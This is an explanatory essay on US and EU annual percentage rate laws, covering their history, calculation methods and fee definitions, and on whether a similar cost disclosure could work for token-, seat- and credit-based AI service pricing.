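# Annual Percentage Rate Laws as a Model for Disclosing the Cost and Terms of AI Services

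## Why lenders must state one annual rate, and how AI services are priced

An annual percentage rate, or APR, is the cost of a loan expressed as a yearly percentage, which the lender calculates by a method set in law. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders in the United States to disclose this figure to borrowers, and the EU's consumer credit directives require lenders there to disclose a similar one. The rate combines interest with most compulsory fees, so that a borrower can compare a car dealer's offer with a bank's. Artificial intelligence (AI) services, such as chatbots and coding assistants, have no such common figure. Their sellers charge by the amount of text a model handles, by the user, by the month or in prepaid credits, and they often combine these methods. No law appears to require them to convert these charges into a single cost. Whether the loan rule would suit AI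 services depends partly on what legislators wanted it to achieve, and they have had several aims over the years.

### Many ways to quote one loan

In the 1910s most American states capped interest at 6 or 7 percent a year, too little to cover the fixed cost of making a small loan, so the caps more or less outlawed small lending. *The Long History of “Truth in Lending”* (Fleming, 2018) begins the history of cost disclosure here, half a century before the federal Truth in Lending Act. In 1916 a group of small lenders formed a trade association and opened talks with the Russell Sage Foundation, a charity that was studying loan sharks and wanted honest lenders to replace them. Together they drafted a model state law, the Uniform Small Loan Law, which combined a higher cap on charges with a rule about how lenders must state them.

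The lenders and the foundation agreed on disclosure but disagreed about its form. Most lenders quoted a discount rate, meaning interest that the lender deducts from the loan before handing over the money, plus a fee for investigating the borrower. One lender explained that 2 percent and a fee of a dollar or two "sounds better" than 3.5 or 4 percent a month, though it might bring in more. The foundation insisted on a single monthly rate that included every fee and applied to the unpaid balance, and it prevailed. The new rate helped licensed lenders look respectable to investors, and it made borrowers wary. Looking back in 1960, a lenders' attorney thought the high figure was meant to "shock the borrower" out of unnecessary loans.

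Nobody involved expected the rate to make lenders compete. According to Fleming, almost every licensed lender in the 1910s and 1920s charged the legal maximum of 3.5 percent a month, so borrowers had nothing to gain by shopping around.

Lenders outside the Uniform Law quoted rates by their own methods. The Morris Plan banks, which lent to people who could find one or two co-signers, advertised "6%". They quoted a discount plus fees, and they had the borrower buy stock certificates in instalments instead of paying down the loan, so on paper the borrower had the use of the whole sum until the end. A Sage Foundation official put the real rate at over 19 percent. When commercial banks moved into small loans in the 1920s and 1930s, some reached the same "6%" by putting the borrower's instalments into a savings account until the loan fell due. Shops used an add-on rate, a percentage of the cash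 price added at the time of sale, so a $100 article on a twelve-month plan at 6 percent cost $106. A shop could also charge cash and credit customers the same $106 and call the credit free.

Each group claimed to be the truthful one. A Morris Plan banker complained that the foundation objected not to the cost of his loans "but only the mode of stating it". The American Bankers Association argued that only its members' discount method told borrowers in advance how many dollars they would pay, and it called the all-inclusive rate deceptive. One banker claimed that the public mistook 3 percent a month for 3 percent a year. On the other side, the president of Household Finance, a licensed lender, warned that if banks kept hiding their rates, competition would force everyone else to hide theirs too.

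Durkin (2008) points out in *Should Consumer Disclosures Be Updated?* that many state laws already required lenders to disclose some price information before the federal law. Some of the old methods had merits. Sellers often quoted the add-on rate as dollars per hundred per year, so a buyer financing $3,000 of a car over three years at $5 per hundred could work out the $450 charge mentally. But the buyer could not easily compare that $5 with a bank's discount or a small lender's monthly rate. Dollar totals allow direct comparison only between loans of the same size and length. According to Durkin, the federal law added one mathematical definition of price for every kind of consumer credit.

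### From warning borrowers to promoting competition

Durkin and Fleming both trace the federal law to Paul Douglas, an economics professor at the University of Chicago who had served on a New Deal consumer board in the 1930s. The board had tried and failed to write the all-inclusive rate into the government's codes for retailers. Illinois elected Douglas to the Senate in 1948. According to the law librarians' chronology, LLSDC's *Truth in Lending Act*, he introduced a four-page bill on 7 January 1960. It would have required lenders to state the finance charge (the cost of credit in dollars) and also to express it as "simple annual interest".

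Douglas's main aim was the one the Sage Foundation had started with. The preamble to the bill attributed excessive borrowing to people's ignorance of what it cost. He mentioned price competition as a secondary benefit. He did not think the rate had to be exact, and told a banker in 1961, "We do not expect great accuracy." He thought it was enough for a borrower to learn that a loan cost 12 percent and not 6.

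His chief opponent was Wallace Bennett of Utah, a Republican senator and former head of the national retailers' association. Bennett asked several experts to work out the annual rate for someone who buys a $20 battery on credit, pays it off in two months and owes $2 for the privilege. The lowest answer was 118.9 percent and the highest 129.5, and the experts reportedly needed at least twenty-five minutes to get there. Most creditors were willing to disclose the cost in dollars, which is how households budget, and objected only to the percentage. Stores with revolving accounts, on which customers buy and repay as they please, raised an objection that was harder to answer. A charge of 1.5 percent a month, multiplied by twelve, makes 18 percent a year, but the rate a customer actually paid could be higher or lower, depending on the dates of purchases and payments. One critic suggested renaming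 the bill "Lies in Lending", and a Harvard Business School professor took the senators through the arithmetic.

For six years Douglas could not get the bill out of the full committee, and in 1966 he lost his seat. William Proxmire of Wisconsin reintroduced it in January 1967 with a new stated purpose of strengthening competition among lenders. By then Massachusetts had passed a similar law without upsetting its credit market. Proxmire also offered to let lenders quote a monthly rate on some revolving accounts, which won Bennett over. The Senate passed the bill by 92 votes to 8 in July 1967, and the House passed its own version by 383 to 4 the following February. The final text dropped the concession on revolving accounts, so every creditor had to state an annual rate. President Johnson signed it on 29 May 1968.

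Congress wrote the new purpose into the opening of the *Consumer Credit Protection Act* (1968), whose first title is the Truth in Lending Act. The consumer was to be able "to compare more readily the various credit terms available to him". This purpose required more precise arithmetic. A rough figure is enough for a warning, but a shopper choosing between 11.5 and 12 percent needs one accurate to a fraction of a point, and the final law allowed most lenders an error of only a quarter of 1 percent. Fleming observes that Douglas's original aims did not call for such precision. She also quotes the legal scholar Edward Rubin, who concluded that the senators settled on disclosure first and then looked for a goal that would justify it. That may be slightly unfair to Douglas, who had named competition among his aims from the start. Still, it is a caution for anyone who wants to copy the rule, because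 a disclosure that works as a warning may be poor for comparison, and vice versa.

Congress also did not mean disclosure to replace limits on price, and section 111 of the Act left state laws on the rates and amounts of credit charges in place. Douglas wrote in 1966 that most other abuses in the credit field were for the states to deal with. The two kinds of rule separated only later, and Fleming thinks largely by coincidence. In 1978 the Supreme Court held in the *Marquette* case that a national bank could charge out-of-state customers whatever its home state allowed. Two years later Congress gave federally insured state banks the same freedom. Banks moved to states with generous rules, with Citibank's credit card business going to South Dakota, and disclosure became the main remaining control on price for most loans. The drafters of 1968 had not planned for that. They also had not foreseen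 that lawyers for poor borrowers would use a missing APR, which was easy to prove, as a strong defence when a creditor sued for payment.

Directive 2008/48/EC harmonised consumer credit law across the European Union. Under it, lenders set out the main terms of a loan on a standard form, including an annual percentage rate of charge. The rate is meant to help consumers compare offers, according to the European Commission's *Consumer Protection in Financial Services*. The same page gives 20 November 2026 as the date from which Directive (EU) 2023/2225 replaces the 2008 directive. The old directive continues to govern agreements signed before that day, as Bandini (2023) explains in *European Union*, for the Law Library of Congress. Directives reach lenders through national legislation, and not every country was ready on time. France had transposed the new rules by an order of September 2025,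 according to Service-Public's *Consumer credit* (2025), but Spain reached the date without having passed its reform, as the newspaper Qué! reported in *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026).

### How sellers charge for AI

The basic unit of AI pricing is the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes tokens as the small units of information its models process and generate. Sellers price tokens by the million, with one price for input, the text that goes into the model, and a higher one for output, the text that comes out. In late 2026, Anthropic charges $8 for a million tokens of input to its model Claude Fable 5.2 and $40 for a million tokens of output, according to the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. These are list prices, which Anthropic keeps separate from temporary promotional prices in its rate card.

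Input and output both include more than a newcomer would guess. Input includes the user's question, the software developer's standing instructions to the model, any documents, and the earlier turns of the conversation if the software sends them again. Output is everything the model generates, including reasoning tokens, as the software company Apidog explains in its guide to Anthropic's prices. Reasoning tokens are those a model produces while it works towards an answer. The user may never see them in full, but sellers usually bill them as output.

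Caching input can lower the bill. If many requests begin with the same long text, the seller can store the processed text and charge less to reuse it. For Fable 5.2, the price is $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. Storing the text costs extra. For Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, plain input is listed at $10 per million tokens, while input stored in the cache is listed at $12.50 per million for five minutes and $20 for an hour.

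Suppose someone sends Fable 5.2 a request of 20,000 tokens, of which 15,000 are already in the cache, and receives an answer of 2,000 tokens. The new input costs 4 cents, the cached input 0.3 cents and the answer 8 cents, for a total of 12.3 cents. If the model also produces 6,000 reasoning tokens, they add 24 cents, which nearly triples the price for the same question and visible answer.

Costs are harder to predict with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps and use other software as they go. Each step uses more tokens, and the buyer seldom knows beforehand how many steps there will be. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra can work this way across code, browsers and professional programs. List prices can also mislead buyers about which model costs less to use. OpenAI reports that Astra cost less per task than earlier models in several evaluations, although its tokens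 cost more.

A single model also has several list prices. On its price page in September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, with separate rates for cached input and for writing to the cache. The input price doubles once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, according to the model's page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A web search costs $10 per thousand calls, and the buyer also pays for the tokens it returns. The computing company Yotta Labs (2026) counted six figures on the price page, besides the two headline ones, that determine what a customer pays.

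Most people never see any of this because they buy a plan. Individuals pay a fixed monthly fee, and firms buy a seat for each employee who uses the service. The fee usually covers a certain amount of use, called the allowance. If a customer exceeds it, the seller may slow the service, stop it, or charge overage, a fee for the extra use. Some sellers bill overage through a meter, and others through credits that the customer buys in advance. The contract determines whether these charges start automatically or only at the customer's request.

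The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, measure usage in units that have little in common. ChatGPT's Pro, Business and Enterprise plans included GPT-6 Astra up to a weekly or monthly cap on messages, according to Yotta Labs in October 2026. From July 2026, subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan and holders of premium seats could use Claude Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly usage limits, according to *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026) by the independent guide Claude Fast. People on Anthropic's cheaper Pro plan or on standard seats needed prepaid credits, which they spent at the same rates per token that software developers pay. OpenAI charges some of its Enterprise customers by the token instead, at $2 per million for input and $10 for output on GPT-6 Sol and at five times those rates on Astra.

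A buyer comparing these offers has to weigh a number of messages, half of a weekly limit and a price per million tokens. Nobody can convert one into another without knowing how long the messages are, how much reasoning the model does and how much of the input comes from a cache. A borrower in 1960 had a similar problem when the bank quoted a discount rate and the shop quoted an add-on rate, each correct by its own method.

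When a lender makes an ordinary instalment loan, it knows at signing how much the customer will borrow and when each payment is due, so it can calculate an annual rate. An AI seller does not know what its customer will ask for next month. Stores with revolving accounts raised much the same objection in the 1960s, but Congress still required them to state an annual rate and gave special instructions for calculating it. It is unclear whether a legislature could do the same for AI services, and whether the figure would be useful to buyers.

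## The annual rate: what it measures and how it is calculated

Regulation Z, the federal rule that implements the Truth in Lending Act, defines the annual percentage rate as a measure that relates the amount and timing of the money a borrower receives to the amount and timing of the money the borrower pays (eCFR, *§ 1026.22 Determination of annual percentage rate*). Because timing matters as well as amount, a $100 loan that costs $8 over a year has a lower rate than one that costs $8 over a month.

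The rate is therefore different from the dollar cost of the loan, though many people treat them as the same. Durkin illustrates this with an imaginary lender, obsessed with the number 2, who charges $22.22 on a two-month loan of $222.22 and $222.22 on a 22-month loan of $2,222.22. The lender doesn't use a percentage to set either charge, but anyone can calculate the APRs afterwards, which are 79.15 percent for the small loan and 10.14 percent for the large one. The large loan costs ten times as many dollars but has a far lower rate because the borrower has ten times the money for eleven times as long. US lenders disclose the dollar cost, called the finance charge, beside the rate.

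### The US calculation

Congress defined the rate for closed-end credit, meaning a fixed sum with a set repayment schedule, in what is now the U.S. Code's *§ 1606. Determination of annual percentage rate*. The rate is the "nominal annual percentage rate" that produces the finance charge when applied to the unpaid balances of the amount financed, which is roughly the money the borrower gets to use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the rules under the Act, gives the calculation method in *Appendix J to Part 1026*.

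The procedure in the appendix is called the actuarial method. The lender first identifies the unit-period, which is the interval between payments that occurs most often in the loan, usually a month. At the end of each unit-period, the unpaid balance goes up by the finance charge earned in that period and down by the borrower's payment. The lender finds the single rate per unit-period that brings the balance to zero with the last payment, then multiplies it by the number of unit-periods in a year.

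Fleming gives the example of a $100 loan of the kind the Morris Plan banks advertised at "6%". The bank deducts $6 of interest and a $2 fee at the start, so the borrower receives $92. Suppose the borrower then repays $100 in twelve equal monthly instalments of $8.33, starting a month after the loan. The amount financed is $92 and the finance charge is $8.

No formula gives the monthly rate directly, so one finds it by trial, looking for the rate at which the payments' present value (their worth today after discounting at that rate) equals $92. At 1 percent a month, twelve payments of $8.33 have a present value of $93.79, so the rate is too low. At 1.5 percent they are worth $90.90, so the rate is too high. Further trials give 1.3067 percent. At that rate, the first month's charge on $92 is $1.20, and the payment of $8.33 brings the balance down to $84.87. The second month's charge is $1.11,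 and the balance falls to $77.64. By the start of the last month the borrower owes $8.23, and the final payment covers that balance and the last charge of 11 cents. The twelve charges add up to $8. Multiplying the monthly rate by twelve gives a US APR of about 15.7 percent.

Fleming calculates a higher rate, "over 17 percent", by dividing the $8 by an average balance of $46. That average is half of $92, which assumes that the debt shrinks evenly from the first day to the last. But the borrower owes the whole $92 for the first month, and the early payments reduce the debt by less than the later ones because more of each goes to the finance charge. The average of the twelve monthly balances is about $51, which gives a rate of 15.7 percent. Fleming's method overstates the rate by nearly two points. This doesn't affect the argument that "6%" was less than half the real rate, but it would matter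 to a shopper.

The full equation in the appendix also covers loans that the lender pays out in stages and payments that fall at odd times:

Σ Aₖ / [(1 + eₖi)(1 + i)^qₖ] = Σ Pⱼ / [(1 + fⱼi)(1 + i)^tⱼ]

On the left, Aₖ is the amount of advance k to the borrower, and qₖ and eₖ are the number of whole unit-periods and the remaining fraction of a unit-period from the start of the loan to that advance. On the right, Pⱼ is the amount of payment j, and tⱼ and fⱼ give the time from the start of the loan to that payment in the same way. The unknown, i, is the rate per unit-period. The $92 loan has one advance, on day one, and no fractional unit-periods, so the equation reduces to 92 = 8.33/(1 + i) + 8.33/(1 + i)² + … + 8.33/(1 + i)¹². The APR is i times the number of unit-periods in a year, times 100.

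Senator Bennett had cited this kind of arithmetic as an argument against the bill. At the signing ceremony, President Johnson singled out Cedric Kroll, the government's actuary at the Treasury, whose office had produced tables that let a shop clerk look up the rate. According to Durkin, Johnson credited those tables with breaking a deadlock that had held up the bill for years. The CFPB still issues such tables, although a spreadsheet can now calculate the rate instantly.

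The method also combines several rates into one. CFPB's *Comment for 1026.22*, part of the official commentary on the regulation, gives the example of a five-year loan of $10,000 at 10 percent for two years, 12 percent for the next two and 14 percent for the last. The composite APR is 10.75 percent, lower than the time-weighted average of 11.6 percent, because the low rate applies while the debt is largest. The same commentary shows why the old add-on rate was a poor guide to the true rate. An add-on rate of 10 percent is equivalent to an APR of 14.94 percent over three months, 18.18 percent over 21 months and 17.27 percent over five years. Durkin recalls the rule of thumb that the true rate was about double the add-on rate, which was only an approximation.

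### The EU calculation

European law starts from the same idea and writes it as one equation, in European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 ANNEX III* (2023):

Σ Cₖ(1 + X)^(−tₖ) = Σ Dₗ(1 + X)^(−sₗ)

The left side adds up the present value of everything the consumer receives, and the right side the present value of everything the consumer pays. The symbols are these:

- X is the APR, the unknown.
- Cₖ is the amount of drawdown number k, a drawdown being a sum the consumer takes from the lender. The sum on the left runs from the first drawdown to the last, number m.
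- tₖ is the time between the first drawdown and drawdown k, in years and fractions of a year, so t₁ is zero.
- Dₗ is the amount of repayment, or payment of charges, number l. The sum on the right runs from the first payment to the last, number m′.
- sₗ is the time between the first drawdown and payment l, again in years.

A year counts as 365 days (366 in a leap year), 52 weeks or 12 equal months. The lender must give the result to at least one decimal place.

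For the $92 loan, t₁ is zero and the payments fall at 1/12, 2/12 and so on up to one year. The value of X that balances the two sides is about 16.9 percent, against 15.7 percent under US law. The rates differ only because of how each method converts the monthly rate i, which is 1.3067 percent in both, to an annual one. The US method multiplies i by twelve, while the EU method compounds it, so that the annual rate is (1 + i)¹² − 1 when all payments are monthly.

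A charge of 2 percent a month, with no fees, produces different APRs in the US and the EU. The US APR is 24 percent, 12 times the monthly rate. The EU APR is 26.8 percent because it includes compounding (1.02 to the twelfth power is 1.268).

The American APR ignores compounding when the rate for a period is converted to a yearly rate, while the European APR includes it. Popular explanations often miss this difference and describe the APR simply as the rate that ignores compounding. Even the American calculation can involve some compounding during the loan. Under the actuarial method, if a payment is less than the finance charge for the period, the lender adds the unpaid part to the balance, where it incurs a finance charge of its own, as the CFPB commentary explains. The regulation also permits an older procedure, the United States Rule, which keeps unpaid interest separate. The two methods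 give the same result whenever payments come at equal intervals.

Some financial experts have long objected to the US APR's use of a simple rate. Durkin replies that Congress in effect chose it, that borrowers pay the same amounts either way, and that either kind of rate allows comparison so long as every lender uses the same one. The last claim holds only among loans with the same payment interval. For example, one lender might charge 2 percent a month on $1,000, collecting $20 monthly and the $1,000 after a year, while another lends $1,000 and collects $1,250 in a single payment at the end of the year. The US APRs are 24 and 25 percent, so the first loan looks cheaper, but the EU APRs are 26.8 and 25 percent, so the second does. The first loan costs $240 and the second $250, but the second lets the borrower keep the interest money until the end of the year. The method lawmakers choose for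 converting payments to an annual rate can therefore determine which loan looks cheaper, even when every lender applies it honestly.

### Contract rates and savings yields

Two other percentages are easy to confuse with the APR. The first is the contract interest rate, which EU law calls the borrowing rate. A lender applies it to a balance to calculate the interest due, and it excludes separate fees. Lenders can also calculate interest without using a percentage. In closed-end credit, the lender usually sets the payments first and then calculates the APR from them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Directive 2008/48/EC* (2012) make the same distinction for Europe. Lenders may calculate simple or compound interest, daily or monthly, as national law allows, and these choices affect the APR only through the amounts and dates of the resulting payments.

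For savings accounts, US banks disclose an annual percentage yield, or APY. The formula in CFPB's *Appendix A to Part 1030* is

APY = 100 × [(1 + interest/principal)^(365/days in term) − 1]

A deposit of $1,000 that earns $30.37 in 182 days has an APY of 6.18 percent. The APY includes compounding, as the EU APR for loans does and the American APR does not. American banks therefore quote the same monthly rate as a higher annual rate to savers than to borrowers. A rate of 2 percent a month is an APR of 24 percent on a loan and an APY of 26.8 percent on a deposit.

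| Rate | What it describes | Separate fees | Compounded over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract interest rate | Interest the lender charges on the balance | Left out | Depends on the contract |
| US APR | All payments against money received | Most compulsory fees included | No |
| EU APR | All payments against money received | Most compulsory fees included | Yes |
| US APY | Interest a saver earns on a deposit | Not applicable | Yes |

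### A two-week loan as a yearly rate

Multiplying instead of compounding changes the annual rate by a point or two on an ordinary instalment loan, but by far more on a very short one. Suppose a lender charges $15 to borrow $100 for 14 days, repaid in a single payment of $115. For such a loan, the US rules treat the whole term as one unit-period, so there are 365/14, or 26.07, unit-periods in a year. The APR is 15 percent times 26.07, or 391 percent.

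Under the EU equation, the annual rate, X, is 1.15 raised to the number of two-week periods in a year, minus one. This gives 3,686 percent if two weeks count as 2/52 of a year, and 3,724 percent if they count as 14/365.

Both figures assume a full year of borrowing, though the borrower may repay sooner. A person who renewed the $100 loan for a year and paid the $15 fee each time would pay about $391 in fees. If the lender instead added each fee to the debt, the $100 would grow to roughly $3,800. A borrower who repays after two weeks pays only the $15 fee. The annual rate is still useful because it lets borrowers compare this loan with a credit card at 24 percent and see that the loan is expensive. But a household deciding whether it can afford the loan needs to know the $15 fee.

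### Why an AI service has no such rate

Every calculation so far has used the amount of money the lender advanced and the length of time the borrower had it. A chatbot subscription has neither, because the seller advances no money and many plans run until the customer cancels.

The lack of a term is the smaller problem, because a rule can set one. US regulators already do this for savings accounts without a maturity date, for which banks calculate the yield on an assumed term of 365 days with no deposits or withdrawals during that time. The EU annex makes similar assumptions for credit with no fixed duration. A one-year term would work equally well for an AI plan.

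No assumption of that sort can replace the principal. If the customer draws down nothing, the left side of the EU equation is zero. The right side is a sum of positive payments, each multiplied by a positive discount factor, so it is positive at any finite rate and the equation has no solution. A similar case arises under American rules. For home equity lines, a lender may choose to state an effective rate for a billing cycle, calculated by dividing the finance charge by the balance it relates to. A $1 minimum charge on a $40 balance comes to 30 percent a year. But if the customer has paid off the balance and the statement still shows a charge, an APR "cannot be determined", according to CFPB's *§ 1026.14 Determination of annual percentage rate*.

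An annual rate is useless for a business that pays for its tokens at the end of the month, even if the month's use of the model counts as credit. The customer receives, say, $50 of service and pays $50 for it, so the rate is zero whatever the price per token. The EU legislature does not regard such arrangements as loans in any case. Recital 24 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) excludes services supplied on a continuing basis for which the consumer pays in instalments while receiving them, and gives insurance as an example.

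Other possible denominators have their own defects. The value of the service to the buyer would be the natural counterpart of a loan's principal, but nobody can observe it, and it differs from one buyer to the next. A seller could instead state extra charges as a percentage of the basic fee, but this would make plans with high basic fees look better. A $20 plan with $8 of typical overage would show 40 percent, and a $25 plan with $5 of typical overage would show 20 percent, although the second plan costs the typical customer $30 and the first costs $28.

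### The exception: paying in advance

One common kind of AI purchase, the annual plan paid in advance, has a true interest rate because the buyer is lending money to the seller. Suppose a plan costs $20 at the start of each month or $200 for a year in advance. A buyer who chooses the annual plan pays $180 more today than a monthly customer, but avoids eleven later payments of $20, a total of $220. This is a loan of $180 to the seller, repaid in eleven monthly instalments of $20.

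The two plans have the same present value at a rate of 3.50 percent a month, which is about 42 percent a year under the US convention and about 51 percent under the EU convention. Few households have a savings account that pays close to that, so the annual plan is an excellent investment for a customer who is sure to stay the full year. It may even be worth carrying a credit card balance at 24 percent to buy it.

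The return depends on the buyer keeping the subscription. Ten monthly payments also come to $200, so a buyer who stops using the service before the tenth month would have done better to pay monthly. One who stops after six months, with no refund, has paid $200 for what would have cost $120. AI models and prices change quickly enough that stopping early is a real possibility.

The figure would have two further drawbacks as a disclosure. It is a return to the buyer, so a higher number is better, the reverse of what borrowers have learned about APRs. It also does not reflect the price. A plan at $200 a month or $2,000 a year has the same 42 percent rate as one at $20 a month or $200 a year. The rate can help a buyer decide how to pay one seller, but it does not help in choosing between sellers.

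Prepaid credits are a loan from the buyer to the seller. If $100 buys $100 of use at the ordinary token prices, the buyer's return is zero, or negative if some credits go unused.

### From a rate to a yearly cost

The procedure for calculating an APR can be applied to AI services, although the percentage itself cannot. A lender lists every payment with its amount and date, fills any gaps with assumptions fixed by law, and converts the result to a basis that all lenders share. An AI seller could do the same, but the final conversion would differ. Lenders divide by the principal so that borrowers can compare loans of different sizes, such as $3,000 and $5,000. When two AI sellers price the same workload, their prices are already comparable, so no division is needed. The result would naturally be an annual-equivalent cost, the amount of money a buyer with a stated pattern of use would pay in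 a year, including all compulsory and usage charges.

It resembles the finance charge more than the APR. Dollar totals in credit allow comparison only between loans of the same size and length, but this measure avoids that weakness because the rule for AI services would set both.

The loan formula's discounting of later payments is probably not worth keeping for AI services. An APR needs discounting because interest is the price of borrowing money over time, but timing makes little difference to a yearly AI bill. At an interest rate of 5 percent, twelve payments of $20 at the start of each month are worth $234.60 today, against $240 undiscounted. To account for that $5.40, legislators would have to choose and defend an interest rate. Buyers can also check a plain sum more easily against their bank statements. Timing matters more in long contracts. A company that pays $36,000 at once for three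 years, instead of $12,000 at the start of each year, gives up about $1,700 at the same 5 percent. A yearly average of $12,000 would hide this difference, but stating when payments are due would be enough to reveal it.

The yearly figure is only as accurate as the pattern of use it assumes. In the earlier example, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 costs 12.3 cents, or 36.3 cents with reasoning tokens. A buyer who sends 100 such requests a month would pay $147.60 a year without reasoning tokens and $435.60 with them. A flat plan at $20 a month would cost $240 a year. If its allowance covered the same work, whether it was cheaper would depend on how long the model reasons.

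## Which charges count towards the total

A yearly cost depends on which charges are counted as well as on the pattern of use. Lenders could make almost any loan look cheap if they chose which fees to count, so credit law defines the cost of a loan in some detail. The US and EU definitions treat interest and most compulsory fees the same way but differ on several other charges. A rule for AI services would have to settle similar questions about seat fees, web searches and credits that expire.

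### The finance charge

Under eCFR's *§ 1026.4 Finance charge*, part of Regulation Z, the finance charge includes any charge that the borrower pays, directly or indirectly, and that the creditor imposes as a condition of the loan or in connection with it. It excludes any charge "of a type payable in a comparable cash transaction".

The cash comparison separates the cost of borrowing from the cost of what the borrower buys. A car buyer pays a registration fee whether they borrow or pay cash, so the fee is not part of the finance charge. If a charge is higher on credit, only the difference counts. The official commentary, CFPB's *§ 1026.4 Finance charge*, gives the example of an escrow agent who charges $100 in a cash sale of property and $150 in a credit sale, which adds $50 to the finance charge. When a seller offers a plot of land for $9,000 in cash or $10,000 on credit, the finance charge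 includes the extra $1,000.

This comparison can miss credit costs that are built into prices. The shop that charged cash and credit customers the same $106 for a $100 article would still have no finance charge to disclose, because its cash customers pay the extra $6 too. Lenders may also leave out costs they absorb as part of doing business, even if they set their prices with those costs in mind.

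Fees that go to a third party count if the lender requires the borrower to use one, even when the borrower chooses which one. If the lender doesn't require the service but keeps part of the fee, that part counts. Fees that borrowers pay to a mortgage broker generally count whether or not the lender requires a broker.

Regulation Z excludes an application fee from the finance charge if the lender charges it to every applicant, including those it turns down. National Mortgage Professional, a trade magazine, describes a dispute over a $35 fee that would count as a finance charge if only approved applicants paid it. The regulation also excludes charges for late payment, default and exceeding a credit limit, but the late payment must be "actual" and "unanticipated". A creditor that routinely lets its customers pay over time, and makes no effort to collect the full amount due, may have to count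 its late fee.

The finance charge also excludes periodic fees for taking part in a credit plan, such as a credit card's annual fee. This exclusion doesn't cover minimum monthly charges or charges for not using a card. Lenders can exclude premiums for credit life insurance only if they don't require the insurance, disclose that fact and the premium in writing, and obtain the borrower's signed or initialled request.

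### The EU's total cost of the credit

The European Union's definition is broader. *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defines the total cost of the credit to the consumer as all costs except notaries' costs, including interest, commissions, taxes and other fees, that the consumer must pay in connection with the agreement and that the creditor knows about. Insurance and other extra services count if the consumer must buy them to get the credit, or to get it "on the terms and conditions marketed". A lender that advertises a low rate available only to people who buy its insurance therefore has to count the premium.

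The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 30* (2023) excludes from the rate charges for breaking the agreement and charges, other than the purchase price, that a cash buyer would also pay. It also requires lenders to assume that both sides will meet their obligations on time. This is reasonable, since a lender cannot know at signing who will miss a due date, but it makes the rate too low for people who often pay late.

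### Moving $30 out of the rate

Suppose a lender gives a borrower $1,000 and collects twelve monthly payments of $91.67, about $1,100 in all. The extra $100 could be all interest, or it could be $70 in interest and a $30 application fee added to the loan. If the lender charges that fee to all applicants, US law excludes it from the finance charge and treats the $30 as part of the money advanced.

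| | Interest only | Interest and fee |
|---|---|---|
| Cash the borrower receives | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Twelve monthly payments | $91.67 | $91.67 |
| Finance charge | $100 | $70 |
| US APR | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| EU APR | 19.5% | 19.5% |

The borrower receives and pays the same amounts on the same dates, but the US APR falls by almost six points. A rival lender that charged 15 percent and no fee would look more expensive than the second version, although its borrower would pay about $17 less. The EU rate stays the same because the fee is compulsory and the lender knows about it. Moving the $30 into late fees would lower both rates.

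### Whether lenders have shifted their prices

There is some evidence that lenders understood this incentive. According to *Truth in Lending*, from the trade publisher BankersOnline, the credit industry for years thought it desirable to leave some fees out, if only to keep the APR from becoming "an astronomical number". Borrowers have also sued over the practice. In the Walker case, excerpted in Open Casebook's *Disclosure Rules*, the plaintiffs alleged a "hidden finance charge". A federal district court considered the alleged charge a cost of doing business, which the lender did not have to disclose, and dismissed the suit on the complaint alone. The Walkers appealed. The case is weak evidence of how lenders behaved, because a complaint contains only allegations.

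Lenders may not always leave out fees deliberately. *Understanding Finance Charges for Closed-End Credit* (Frogge, 2017), written by a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that finance charge violations were among those that Federal Reserve examiners cited most often. It attributes the errors largely to the difficulty of classifying so many kinds of fee. Leaving out a fee that belongs in the finance charge lowers the stated rate, but it is risky because the lender may have to repay customers. Legally shifting charges into fees that don't count towards the total also has a drawback, since a lender that charges rejected applicants $30 may lose some people who would otherwise have applied.

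The evidence that lenders had a motive to move charges out of the total is stronger than the evidence of how much of the price they moved. It may be enough for someone drafting a rule on AI, because defining the total broadly at the start is easier than adding charges to it later. A broad definition would still not end the arguments. When officials considered counting every fee on a loan, BankersOnline predicted that lenders would turn their attention to what constitutes a fee.

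### The charges on AI price lists

Fixed fees are the easiest AI charges to see, but they don't always include any usage. Under Anthropic's current Enterprise plan, the seat fee covers access only, and the customer pays separately for every token, according to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*. Older contracts included a usage allowance, but they switch to the new model at renewal. Runbear (2026), a software vendor, gives the price as $20 per seat per month, and Anthropic's *Purchase and manage seats on Enterprise plans* sets a minimum of 20 seats. A firm therefore commits to at least $4,800 a year before anyone uses the model.

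Customers pay for input that they did not write. If a developer lets Claude operate a web browser, the instructions for the browser tool add about 6,600 input tokens to a request, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2, those tokens cost 5.3 cents, or 0.13 cents if they are already in the cache. Reasoning tokens should also count towards the total, since the output prices in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* cover both "response and reasoning".

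Providers differ in how they charge for caching as well as in how much. Anthropic and OpenAI charge once for storing text. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the price for GPT-6.2 Astra as $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours. For some models, Google charges for storage by the hour. The rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash is 50 cents per million tokens per hour until the end of 2026, and a dollar after that.

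A web search tool with a higher price per search can cost less overall, because some providers also charge for the search results. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand searches and bills the results as input tokens, both when the model first reads them and in later turns of the conversation. Google gives customers 5,000 free searches a month and then charges $14 per thousand, but doesn't charge for the tokens in the results. A search that returns 5,000 tokens costs 5 cents on Fable 5.2 and 1.4 cents on Gemini after the free searches run out.

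Other tools have their own charges. OpenAI charges from 3 cents to $1.92 for a 20-minute session in a container, an isolated computer where the model can run code. It also charges for stored files by the gigabyte per day. Anthropic bills some customers for running code even if the model never runs any, because it loads their files in advance.

Some surcharges depend on the size, speed or location of the work. On Claude Haiku 5.5, a prompt of 100,000 tokens costs 1 cent, but one of 101,000 tokens costs just over 5 cents, because the higher price applies to the whole request. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge double for their fast modes. All three companies charge 10 percent more to keep processing in a particular region.

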